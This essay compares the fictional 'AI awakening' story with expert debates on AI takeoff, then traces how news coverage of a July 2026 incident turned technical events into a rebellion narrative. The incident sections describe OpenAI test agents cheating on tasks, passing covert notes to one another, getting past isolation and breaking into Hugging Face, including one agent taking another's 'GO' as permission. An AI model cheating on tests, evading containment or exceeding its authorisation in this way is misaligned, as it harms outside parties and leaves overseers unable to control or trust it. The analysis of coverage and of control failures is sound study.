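# The story of AI suddenly waking up, compared with expert debates on how fast AI capabilities will grow

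## The awakening story, its origins and the terms of the takeoff debate

Popular writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often tells the awakening story, in which a machine becomes conscious at a particular moment, discovers that it has wishes of its own, and frees itself from the people who built it. Many people know this story from films long before they read it in a newspaper.

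Researchers who study the same dangers mostly argue about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, rather than about AI waking up. They disagree about how long takeoff would last and whether ability would follow a trend that people could observe or jump well above it. They also disagree about whether humans might lose control in a single act or gradually. Whether a machine could be conscious is also an open question, but answering it requires different evidence.

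People easily confuse the awakening story with the debate over how fast AI capabilities will grow. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The date was then nicknamed "Skynet Day", as Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. Skynet is the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. It is the best example of the awakening story because its writers gave it a timetable.

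### Four claims and one timetable

The awakening story makes four claims:

- **The moment.** A single instant divides the machine as a tool from the machine as something else.
- **The mind.** At that instant consciousness switches on.
- **The will.** The new mind has aims that nobody gave it.
- **The escape.** The machine breaks free, out of its confinement or out of reach of the off switch.

Each of these could be true without the others. A machine might be conscious and perfectly obedient. A program with no inner life might copy itself to a computer its owners cannot reach, simply because doing so helps with the task they set. If machines ever have minds, those minds might develop gradually, as a child's seems to.

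*Terminator 2* (1991) has all four. A reprogrammed killer robot from the future tells Sarah Connor how the world will end. Within three years, a firm called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its machines fly American stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers and begins to learn "at a geometric rate", a line Kellman and Bahr quote. At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires on Russia, counting on the Russian counterstrike to destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

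The film gives a time of day only for Skynet's self-awareness, which follows several years of procurement and 25 days of learning. "Geometric" growth means multiplication by a fixed factor in each period. The film doesn't give the factor, so suppose that Skynet's ability doubles daily. By 29 August it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power of 25, or about 33.5 million. The curve has no jump, and nothing on it corresponds to 2:14 a.m., because ability doubles every day from the first to the last. But each day's gain exceeds all the earlier gains combined, and on 22 August ability is still less than one per cent of its level a week later. An operator who checked only on those two dates would think that Skynet's ability had exploded.

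The escape is also a little odd, since Skynet does not break out of anything. The government has already put it in charge of the bombers and missiles, and at the decisive moment it refuses to let anyone switch it off. Skynet has the same role in the first film, from 1984, where the soldier Kyle Reese describes a defence network "trusted to run it all", which decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". Only in the third film, from 2003, does Skynet spread over the internet disguised as a computer virus.

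### The machines before Skynet

The oldest well-known ancestor of the Skynet story is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". Its robots have minds and wills and they revolt, but there is no single moment when they wake. They are artificial workers of flesh and blood, assembled on an island and sold everywhere. Now and then one of them throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. According to the plot summary in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the managers treat these fits as a product defect, while Helena, a visitor who marries the general manager, prefers to see them as signs of an emerging soul.

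Dr. Gall, who works at the factory, secretly begins altering the robots at Helena's urging, mainly by changing their "irritability". He alters a few hundred over three years, which the firm's bookkeeper calculates is one in every million. One of them is Radius, whom Helena has put in the library so that he can read everything. "I don't want a master," he tells her. "I want to be master over others." Soon a robot organisation in Le Havre orders robots throughout the world to kill mankind. The robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships.

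The revolt seems sudden to Domin, the general manager, although he ordered a warship six months earlier because "there were signs". As the robots surround the house, Čapek's characters argue about the cause. Gall blames his own experiment and thinks the robots have "ceased to be machines". Busman, who keeps the books, blames the number of robots and the customers who kept ordering them. By then, governments had bought robots as soldiers, and women had stopped bearing children. The play can also be read as a story about humans gradually losing control, alongside the story of the uprising. The image of waking appears in one line. Gall has made a beautiful, listless robot who goes about as if in a dream and is not one of the killers. He sometimes imagines that if she were to "wake up only for a moment" she would kill him for having made her.

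Awakening stories began to give an exact moment of awakening when they turned to electronic networks. Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the first half of the 1960s, opens at 0150 Greenwich Mean Time on 1 December, when every telephone in the world starts to ring; a reader quotes the sentence in the online thread *Help me find an old sci-fi short story* (2006). The telephone system has become so interconnected that it behaves like a newborn baby. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* reproduces a summary by the journalist John Markoff, in which the infant network causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Like a baby, the network has wants but hardly a plan, so its will is faint, and the harm comes from the systems that the telephone lines connect to.

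Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) suggests how a computer could wake up. A computer on the Moon steers freight and has almost no other work, so the authorities keep adding hardware to it. *Mycroft Holmes, the First AI* (Reiss-Davis, 2005) reproduces the passage. The narrator, a computer technician, puts the human brain at about ten billion neurons and says that by its third year the machine had more than one and a half times as many "neuristors", the novel's electronic equivalent. The next paragraph reads, in full, "And woke up." The narrator declines to argue over whether a machine can "really" be self-aware, but he reports that psychologists believe awareness arises automatically once a brain has enough connections.

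That theory connects growing capability to waking up, and *Terminator 2* leaves it out. If enough computing power automatically produces consciousness, a chart of growing capability also shows how close a machine is to waking, and one date can mark both the capability threshold and the awakening. Otherwise, the chart can't be used to predict an awakening. Heinlein's narrator gives no evidence for the theory, which a novel doesn't require.

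Mike, as the technician names the computer, also differs from Skynet. He likes jokes, makes friends and joins the lunar colonists' revolt against Earth, working for their independence, not his own. When bombardment severs his connections, he stops speaking, and after the repairs he is an ordinary computer again. The reviewer Algis Budrys suspected that Mike had been manipulating the humans all along to improve his own position.

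D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, published in the same year and filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, has no awakening. The American president gladly hands control of his nuclear arsenal to a computer, though its designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts. Colossus discovers that the Soviets have built a counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it, and from then on the machine rules by threat. The plot depends on humans handing over authority in an orderly way and with good intentions, and it would be much the same whether or not Colossus is conscious.

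| Work | The moment | The mind | The will | The escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | No: three years of alterations | Yes, in the altered robots | Yes | Armed revolt |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1960s) | Yes, to the minute | Yes, a newborn's | Faint | Takeover of connected systems |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Yes, but without a date | Yes | In part: Mike takes the colonists' side | No |
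| *Colossus* (1966) | A switching-on, with no waking | Unimportant to the plot | Yes | No: the president hands over the missiles |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Yes, to the minute | Yes | Yes | Resistance to shutdown |

None of these machines starts out confined. Their owners arm them, connect them or put them in charge well before anything goes wrong, and the dramatic scene comes after a long period of voluntary dependence. An essay read at a NASA-sponsored symposium is a better source than any of the five for a machine that escapes confinement.

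### An explosion that needs no mind

Technical writers have openly borrowed from these stories. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in a Canadian AI association's magazine, uses *Colossus*, which it calls "a plausible scenario", to introduce the problem of controlling a machine far more intelligent than any human. An earlier argument, on which most later discussion of takeoff rests, also borrowed from such stories.

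That argument comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. He gave talks on it in October 1962 and January 1963, within a few years of Clarke's story. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

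Good's reasoning doesn't depend on consciousness. He defined the machine by what it can do, so one with no experiences would still set off the explosion if it were good enough at designing its successor. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and much of his paper concerns the human brain, but he was interested in the brain as an engineer looking for ways to achieve the same performance. He had already linked the danger to the machines' aims rather than their awareness in a 1959 IBM lecture. There he said that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

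The argument does not establish how fast machines would improve or whether the first ultraintelligent machine would appear abruptly, and both questions matter for the takeoff debate. Each machine may be a better designer than the one before, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and the premises do not determine which effect is stronger. The word "explosion" implies a speed that the premises do not establish. Engineers might also approach the first ultraintelligent machine over decades, through a long series of machines that were nearly good enough. Later summaries tend to add a claim about speed. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that self-improving machines would go on to improve further, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". They added "quickly" to the passage they were summarising,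 in which Good wrote "left far behind".

People have also quoted the passage in shortened forms. Two more sentences follow the remark about docility, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* prints them in full. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on these risks, ends its quotation before the condition about docility. The most influential person to quote the passage, a science-fiction novelist, kept that condition but replaced the two sentences about science fiction with an ellipsis.

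### How Vinge brought the waking back

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, predicted in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He called this point the Singularity and said the old ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

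His case for speed follows Good's but adds an argument from biology. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because every variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still could outpace us by a similar margin. They could also work on making even more capable minds, so the change might come "in the blink of an eye". The argument does not require the new minds to feel anything.

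Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence and describes two of them in terms of waking: computers that are "awake", and large networks that may "wake up" together with their users. The other two are close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He writes that when superhuman intelligence arrives, if networks have spread widely enough, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". He also imagines a future in which computer hardware stops improving too early, so that nothing would ever "wake up" and the runaway would never come. He mentions the waking and the runaway together there as though they were one event, although his argument for the runaway never uses the waking.

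It is hard to tell how literally he meant it. He puts the words in quotation marks and hedges with "may seem as if". But elsewhere in the essay he writes of "self-aware machines", and he implies that his forecast would fail if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, both sceptics about machine minds, were right. A reader who concluded that the Singularity is the moment when computers become conscious would be misreading him only slightly.

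The locked room also comes from this essay. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with limited access to outside data and with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. At that ratio, half a minute for them is about a year for you. Over years of your own time, Vinge argued, you would surely find a way out. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted version, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

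The example gives good reason to think a machine could escape, but much less reason to think it would want to. The prisoner in the example is you, and you would want to leave, so the example includes the wish to escape without any argument for it. Someone who doubts that a machine would want to get out can accept every number in the example and still doubt it. Answering that doubt requires a separate account of why a machine built for some task would resist confinement.

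The essay also tells a much slower story, without an awakening. Vinge expected decades of visible signs, as automation moved into higher-level jobs and radical ideas became commonplace ever faster. He thought that combining people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI on its own. Engineers were already developing such combinations in 1993, though most did not recognise them as a step towards superhuman ability.

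### Speed, jumps and experience

The awakening story merges three questions that the technical debate keeps apart: how fast capability grows, whether it jumps, and whether anything is conscious.

The debate about speed concerns takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. *Fast* and *slow takeoff* describe how long that period lasts and how much warning it gives. The labels mislead newcomers, because a "slow" takeoff can still mean only a few years. Researchers define the boundary between the two differently, and one well-known test, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses how quickly the world economy doubles.

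Researchers use the term *discontinuity* for a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted, whether that trend was fast or slow. Suppose a system scores 1 on some open-ended measure and its score doubles every year. A score of 16 after four years is rapid growth but exactly on trend. A score of 128 after four years is a discontinuity, because the trend would not have reached that level until three years later. A score that steadily doubles every week grows far faster but contains no discontinuity. A system can also have a discontinuity without sustained growth, if it jumps once and then barely improves for a decade.

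*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. An *intelligence explosion*, as the term is now used, is the runaway growth in capability that this loop might cause. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, for example if AI takes over a share of AI research but progress only keeps its old pace because the remaining problems have become harder.

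Under these distinctions, Vinge's essay makes three separate claims. The "blink of an eye" is a claim about speed. The protest of his imagined researchers, that they were only "tweaking some parameters", describes a discontinuity, in which a small change to the machine brings a huge change in what it can do. "Awake" is about consciousness. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Measurements of how fast AI systems improve can help test the claim about speed and, with enough data points, the claim about discontinuity, but they don't show whether the systems experience anything.

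In the awakening story, *consciousness* means subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain, though news reports often use the word for consciousness in general. Neither word describes a skill, so a system could gain every skill engineers want it to have without settling whether it has experiences.

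Several technical terms are easily confused with these. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act and pursue goals without step-by-step human direction. A self-driving car has a good deal of autonomy, but people don't infer from this that it has feelings. *Situational awareness* means a model's usable knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, such as the knowledge that its developers are testing it. A model has situational awareness in the technical sense if it can act on this information, whether or not it has any inner experience. Readers who see the phrase in a headline can easily take "awareness" to mean the kind of self-awareness Skynet gains in *Terminator 2*.

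The nearest technical counterpart to the awakened machine's will is *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In the film, Skynet becomes hostile when it becomes self-aware, with no other cause. A misaligned system may instead have got its goal from people who now regret it, because they specified the wrong thing or because training rewarded something slightly different from what they intended. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* dismisses Hollywood's "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" as "just silly" and says the real problem is machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want. A capable machine with the wrong goal could still do most of what Skynet does, without malice or waking up.

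The last term, *framing*, comes from the study of communication and means presenting an issue so that certain causes, dangers and remedies stand out. A journalist could frame the same incident in two ways without getting any facts wrong. If the journalist writes that a machine woke up, the cause is mysterious, the danger is rebellion, and the natural remedy is to be ready to switch the machine off. If the journalist writes that a company gave a poorly specified goal to a capable system with too much access, the cause is a series of decisions by identifiable people, and the remedies include testing, restrictions on access and legal liability.

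## How news reports turn technical events into awakenings

A technical incident can become an awakening story without anyone making anything up. A company or researcher describes what happened, a journalist swaps some of the verbs for livelier ones, someone compares the incident to a film, an editor writes a headline, and other outlets shorten the article. Each person may work honestly from the previous account. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is unusually easy to follow through these steps because both companies involved published their own accounts and many outlets worked from the same few paragraphs.

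### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off protections included in the versions its customers use. The test, called ExploitGym, gave the agents hacking puzzles in an environment that OpenAI had cut off from the open internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway. They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers, and they broke into its systems to look.

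OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking whether other agents had found a missing file. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began sharing information through such notes, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. In early July their activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. By 8 July agents were online again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the runs.

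*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They counted about 1,200 agents using the unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July. Much of what the agents did was pointless. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

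The events lasted almost ten weeks and involved many agents, some of which interfered with each other. OpenAI doesn't try to identify a single turning point, and it would be hard to do so.

### From "hyperfocused" to "rogue"

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. The company described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It also wrote of an "attacker" and wondered which model the attacker had used, as if a person had launched the agents on purpose. "Autonomous" here had its technical meaning, that nobody was directing each step. One reader commented under the post that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2". Another replied, "Terminator 3, but yeah", which is the better match because Skynet spreads over the internet in the third film.

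Five days later, in its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) supplied the missing purpose, writing that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". It disclosed that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The words "rogue", "escaped" and "decided" do not appear in the statement. OpenAI still described the models in mental terms, writing not only that they were "hyperfocused" but also that they "inferred" where the answers might be and looked for a way to "cheat". The statement did not mention the activity in May, or that an internal team had noticed some of it at the time, which OpenAI disclosed in August.

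By the next day, news reports were using different verbs. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Claire Cameron (2026) reported for Scientific American that an agent "went rogue", citing OpenAI's blog post. She also wrote that it "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) of the German broadcaster DW also attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI. OpenAI had written that the models inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers, but Fatimah wrote that they "decided to target" it.

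A security engineer might call any program rogue if it acts outside its permissions, and by that standard the word is fair. But most readers will know it from rogue elephants and rogue spies, which have turned on their own side. The new wording therefore suggests that the agent rebelled, and because both articles attribute the wording to OpenAI, it also suggests that the company admitted this, which it never did. Both articles make clear that the agent was taking part in a test, but neither mentions that OpenAI had deliberately made it more willing to hack by reducing its refusals.

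"Decided" is harder to object to, because people say a chess program decides on a move without meaning that it has a will. But in the same sentence as "rogue", the word suggests a choice made against someone.

"Learned" causes a different confusion. In their Associated Press (AP) article on "Skynet Day", Kellman and Bahr write of AI "learning and acting in ways its creators did not anticipate". Engineers use "learning" for what happens in training, when a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well, but a newspaper reader is more likely to imagine a machine suddenly having an idea. Learning in the engineers' sense did play a part. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run behind the model mainly responsible, and that the training had reinforced it. The change took weeks and resulted from what the company's own scoring rewarded.

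The word "escaped" isn't false, since the agents did get past a barrier that OpenAI relied on, but it suggests that they are now somewhere else. OpenAI's accounts describe agents whose actions reached other companies' computers, but don't mention any copy of a model leaving OpenAI. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test runs and deactivated the research model.

Other journalists did not use this vocabulary. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), could describe a fault in any product. Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI*, a newsletter for Fortune, used "accidentally compromised" in the headline. The breach was an accident on OpenAI's part, but the phrase plays down the agents' purposeful work, which went on for days.

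### "Skynet Day"

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), written by three AP reporters and published by ABC News on 23 July, is one of the more complete early articles. The reporters open by describing a development "once seen only in science fiction" and write that the technology "apparently decided on its own" to target Hugging Face. But they also report that OpenAI had assigned the models a hacking task and reduced the guardrails, and that some people found the result unsurprising for that reason. The full article covers most of what OpenAI had disclosed, but people who read only the headline would learn only about the breakout.

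The same agency's "Skynet Day" article followed three days later. Kellman and Bahr mention a "test corral", but not that the test was about hacking or that OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals. Instead, they write that the breakout reminded many people of the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use an elevator, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and "the self-aware HAL 9000", the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, deciding to kill the astronauts. The queen and the velociraptors are rather good comparisons, because they are animals that turn out to be clever enough to get past their barriers, and neither has to wake up first. HAL adds the idea of self-awareness, and in the next paragraph Kellman and Bahr write that films foresaw people driving technology forward "until it becomes self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity".

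The reporters never claim that OpenAI's model was self-aware. Their references to the Terminator films suggest it, so there is no factual error to correct. They even include a disclaimer in the twelfth paragraph that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

Kellman and Bahr describe "Skynet Day" as shorthand for 22 July, "when real-life AI sent a chill around the world". But OpenAI's timeline of the agents' activity ends on 19 July, and the company announced its part in the affair on the 21st. The nickname therefore marks a day when people were reading about the events, whereas Skynet's date in the story is when it becomes self-aware.

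AP's headline was fairly careful, with "so-called" before the nickname and "For some" before the claim that the day had come too close to science fiction. Fortune (2026) also ran the article. A day after it first appeared, the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News printed a shortened version titled *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*. The newspaper dropped both qualifiers from the headline and cut the sentence saying that Skynet is not at hand. It kept the mention of HAL and the line about self-aware technology, but also a later remark that Skynet and its cyborgs "remain in the fictional realm".

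AI wrote the most condensed version of the story. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise it. One entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It describes a rogue system that escaped and hacked Hugging Face "on July 22, 2026", which is the date of the headlines, not the attack. It omits the hacking test and the lowered safeguards.

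| Account | Date in July | What the models did | Test of hacking ability mentioned? | Lowered safeguards mentioned? | Self-awareness mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 | Were "hyperfocused" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cameron | 22 | "Went rogue" | Only as "a security test" | No | No |
| Fatimah | 22 | "Went rogue" | Yes | No | No |
| ABC News | 23 | "Broke free" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kellman and Bahr | 26 | "Escaped" | No | No | Yes, through films |
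| Hürriyet Daily News | 27 | "Escaped" | No | No | Yes, through films |
| OECD | 26 | "Escaped containment" | No | No | No |

Reporters with more space and another day to work restored some of the qualifications on 23 July, but these disappeared again when the story moved from technology news to cultural commentary. The incident database entry in the last row matters more than its readership might suggest, because researchers and officials use such databases as a record of what AI systems have done.

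### Four other cases

The story that a Facebook AI had awakened in 2017 came almost entirely from news reports. Facebook researchers had trained two chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Because they rewarded the bots for good deals and not for good English, the bots drifted into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted software that could negotiate with people, so they changed the set-up to keep the bots to English. About six weeks after the work came out, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented a secret language, and some claimed the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

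In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that he believed LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot he had been testing, was sentient. The Post's headline described him as an engineer "who thinks the company's AI has come to life", but many later versions of the story treated his belief as a discovery. Lemoine also published a conversation, assembled from several sessions, in which LaMDA described itself as a person. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked if that was true. A system trained to continue conversations plausibly would be likely to say yes, so the transcript is weak evidence of sentience. Google, which had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim, said that its specialists had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support him. It later dismissed him for breaking confidentiality rules.

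In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent about two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes called itself Sydney. He asked it about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. It produced a speech about wanting to be free and alive, and later produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. The Times put "I Want to Be Alive" in the headline over the transcript, although Roose wrote in his column that he knew Sydney was not sentient. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and within days it limited users to five exchanges per session. Readers were right to find the conversation alarming, because Microsoft had released a product that it could not reliably control. The chatbot's statements about wanting to live were an example of that problem,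 since Roose's questions had led it to produce them.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Humans could watch while agents posted about their own consciousness, founded a joke religion and discussed how to talk in private. Well-known figures in technology compared it to the beginning of a takeoff, and screenshots spread quickly. Then researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that the site's database was unsecured. Its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and nothing prevented a human from posting as an agent. Nobody could tell how much of the most startling material came from agents acting unprompted, from agents following people's instructions, or from people typing it themselves.

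Moltbook made many observers suspicious of stories about agents conspiring on message boards. Four months after it opened, agents at OpenAI had begun passing notes to each other without permission, and in that case no human was writing them.

### How much AI coverage is about losing control

Content analyses, in which researchers sort large numbers of articles by subject, give a better sense of how common each kind of story is than famous cases do, because people remember famous cases for being strange.

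For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 by topic. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest that followed ChatGPT. They identified three main arguments. The first, about method, is whether people design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from the bottom up as developers add computing power. The second, about mind, is where AI falls between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind". The third, about morality, is mainly whether to slow development or speed it up. The awakening story takes an extreme position in the first two arguments, since its machine acquires abilities that nobody designed and has a mind. These findings place the question of machine minds near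 the centre of public discussion, though it may not feature in many articles.

The best source for a count of articles about harm is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out the 12,385 that reported some negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own labels on 300 examples.

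Among the American articles, 37.3 per cent reported social, economic or environmental harm, which includes effects on jobs and inequality. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 31.1 per cent, discrimination and toxic content in 20.2 per cent, failures and safety problems of AI systems in 20.0 per cent, and misinformation in 19.5 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can report several harms.

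Loss of control belongs mainly under failures and safety problems, a category that also covers many other concerns. In that category, left-leaning American outlets mostly complained that systems were unreliable, for example that ChatGPT has only crude guardrails. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about catastrophe, including human extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. AI escaping human control must therefore account for well under a fifth of these articles, and an even smaller share of all AI news. None of the seven categories is about consciousness, so an article like the one on LaMDA would have counted only for any other harm it mentioned.

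*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 27 countries. It found 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, and it lists existential risks fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks and behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive ones. This is only partial confirmation, because both studies drew on the same news database over the same period. Both also had to leave out most paywalled articles and everything not in English, and they counted each article equally, however many people read or shared it.

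Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of New York Times articles about AI, up to 2016. Anthis and colleagues cite them for finding that concern about losing control was growing, along with hope for benefits such as better health care. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the period. Both of the 2025 studies stop in October 2024, so they are no basis for estimating the subject's share of coverage in the summer of 2026.

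### Whether the coverage was sensational

Some critics thought the coverage of the July incident was overheated from the start. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, mocked stories about an AI that went "rogue" and "escaped confinement", though he found the event itself fascinating. The law professor Kate Klonick made a more developed criticism, mainly of OpenAI rather than the press.

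Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that OpenAI had described its own failure "in the register of awe". She said its account presented the models as so capable and persistent that they got out, which would leave readers impressed by the product. She borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so helps to advertise them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told the AP reporters that investors hear a story about dangerous models as a story about powerful ones. Klonick preferred to explain the escape as ordinary carelessness, writing that the models got out "because someone left the door open". She also quoted the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

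Evidence that OpenAI published a month later supports much of this. The company found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that monitoring did not cover these tests.

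Lax security explains the breach less well. OpenAI had tested the isolation, and the agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. When the company repaired the damage, the agents found another way through. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company would rather report a skilled break-in than admit to weak security. Still, the agents needed considerable skill, as well as poor supervision, to find a second route after the repair.

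Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responded to the critics by addressing three dismissive arguments its writer had seen online. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The first argument was that the whole thing was marketing. He answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models and attacked a partner without noticing for days, which was unlikely to win customers. Klonick also rejected the idea that the company had staged the breach, so this answer doesn't address her complaint about its tone. The second argument was that software has no intentions beyond its prompt. He replied that developers train these models to achieve objectives and that the models go to increasing lengths to do so, while the developers remain responsible. The third was that the models aren't sentient. He agreed that they aren't sentient in the way a human being is, but thought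 this hardly mattered to a company whose servers they were breaking into.

Reporters who wrote that the models acted on their own were right, and critics who call this sensational are disputing the best-documented part of the story. In August OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and one agent had described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before the group continued. "Broke free from human control" was roughly true for some days, until staff noticed and stopped the runs. The talk of self-awareness comes only from films, and nothing in either company's account suggests that the agents wanted freedom. They used the internet to look for test answers.

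Sober wording can also mislead. OpenAI's restrained July statement left out the agents' messages to each other. The far more informative August account is full of "swarms" and a "collective", words the agents had used for themselves. Between the two, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's restrictions. The Platformer columnist called this "the stuff of sci-fi", and his post about it drew widespread scorn. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July attack. A month later OpenAI confirmed that agents had left one another notes on how to get online.

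## Whether a dangerous AI would have to be conscious

Platformer's columnist thought that if AI agents were breaking into a company's servers, it hardly mattered to the company whether they were sentient. Many researchers take the same view of larger dangers, arguing that an AI becomes dangerous when it is capable enough and pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, whether or not it feels anything. Their argument removes consciousness from the awakening story but keeps something close to the will and the escape. It also gives the AI a reason to escape, whereas Vinge assumed in his example of the locked house that the prisoner would want to leave.

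### The robot and the off switch

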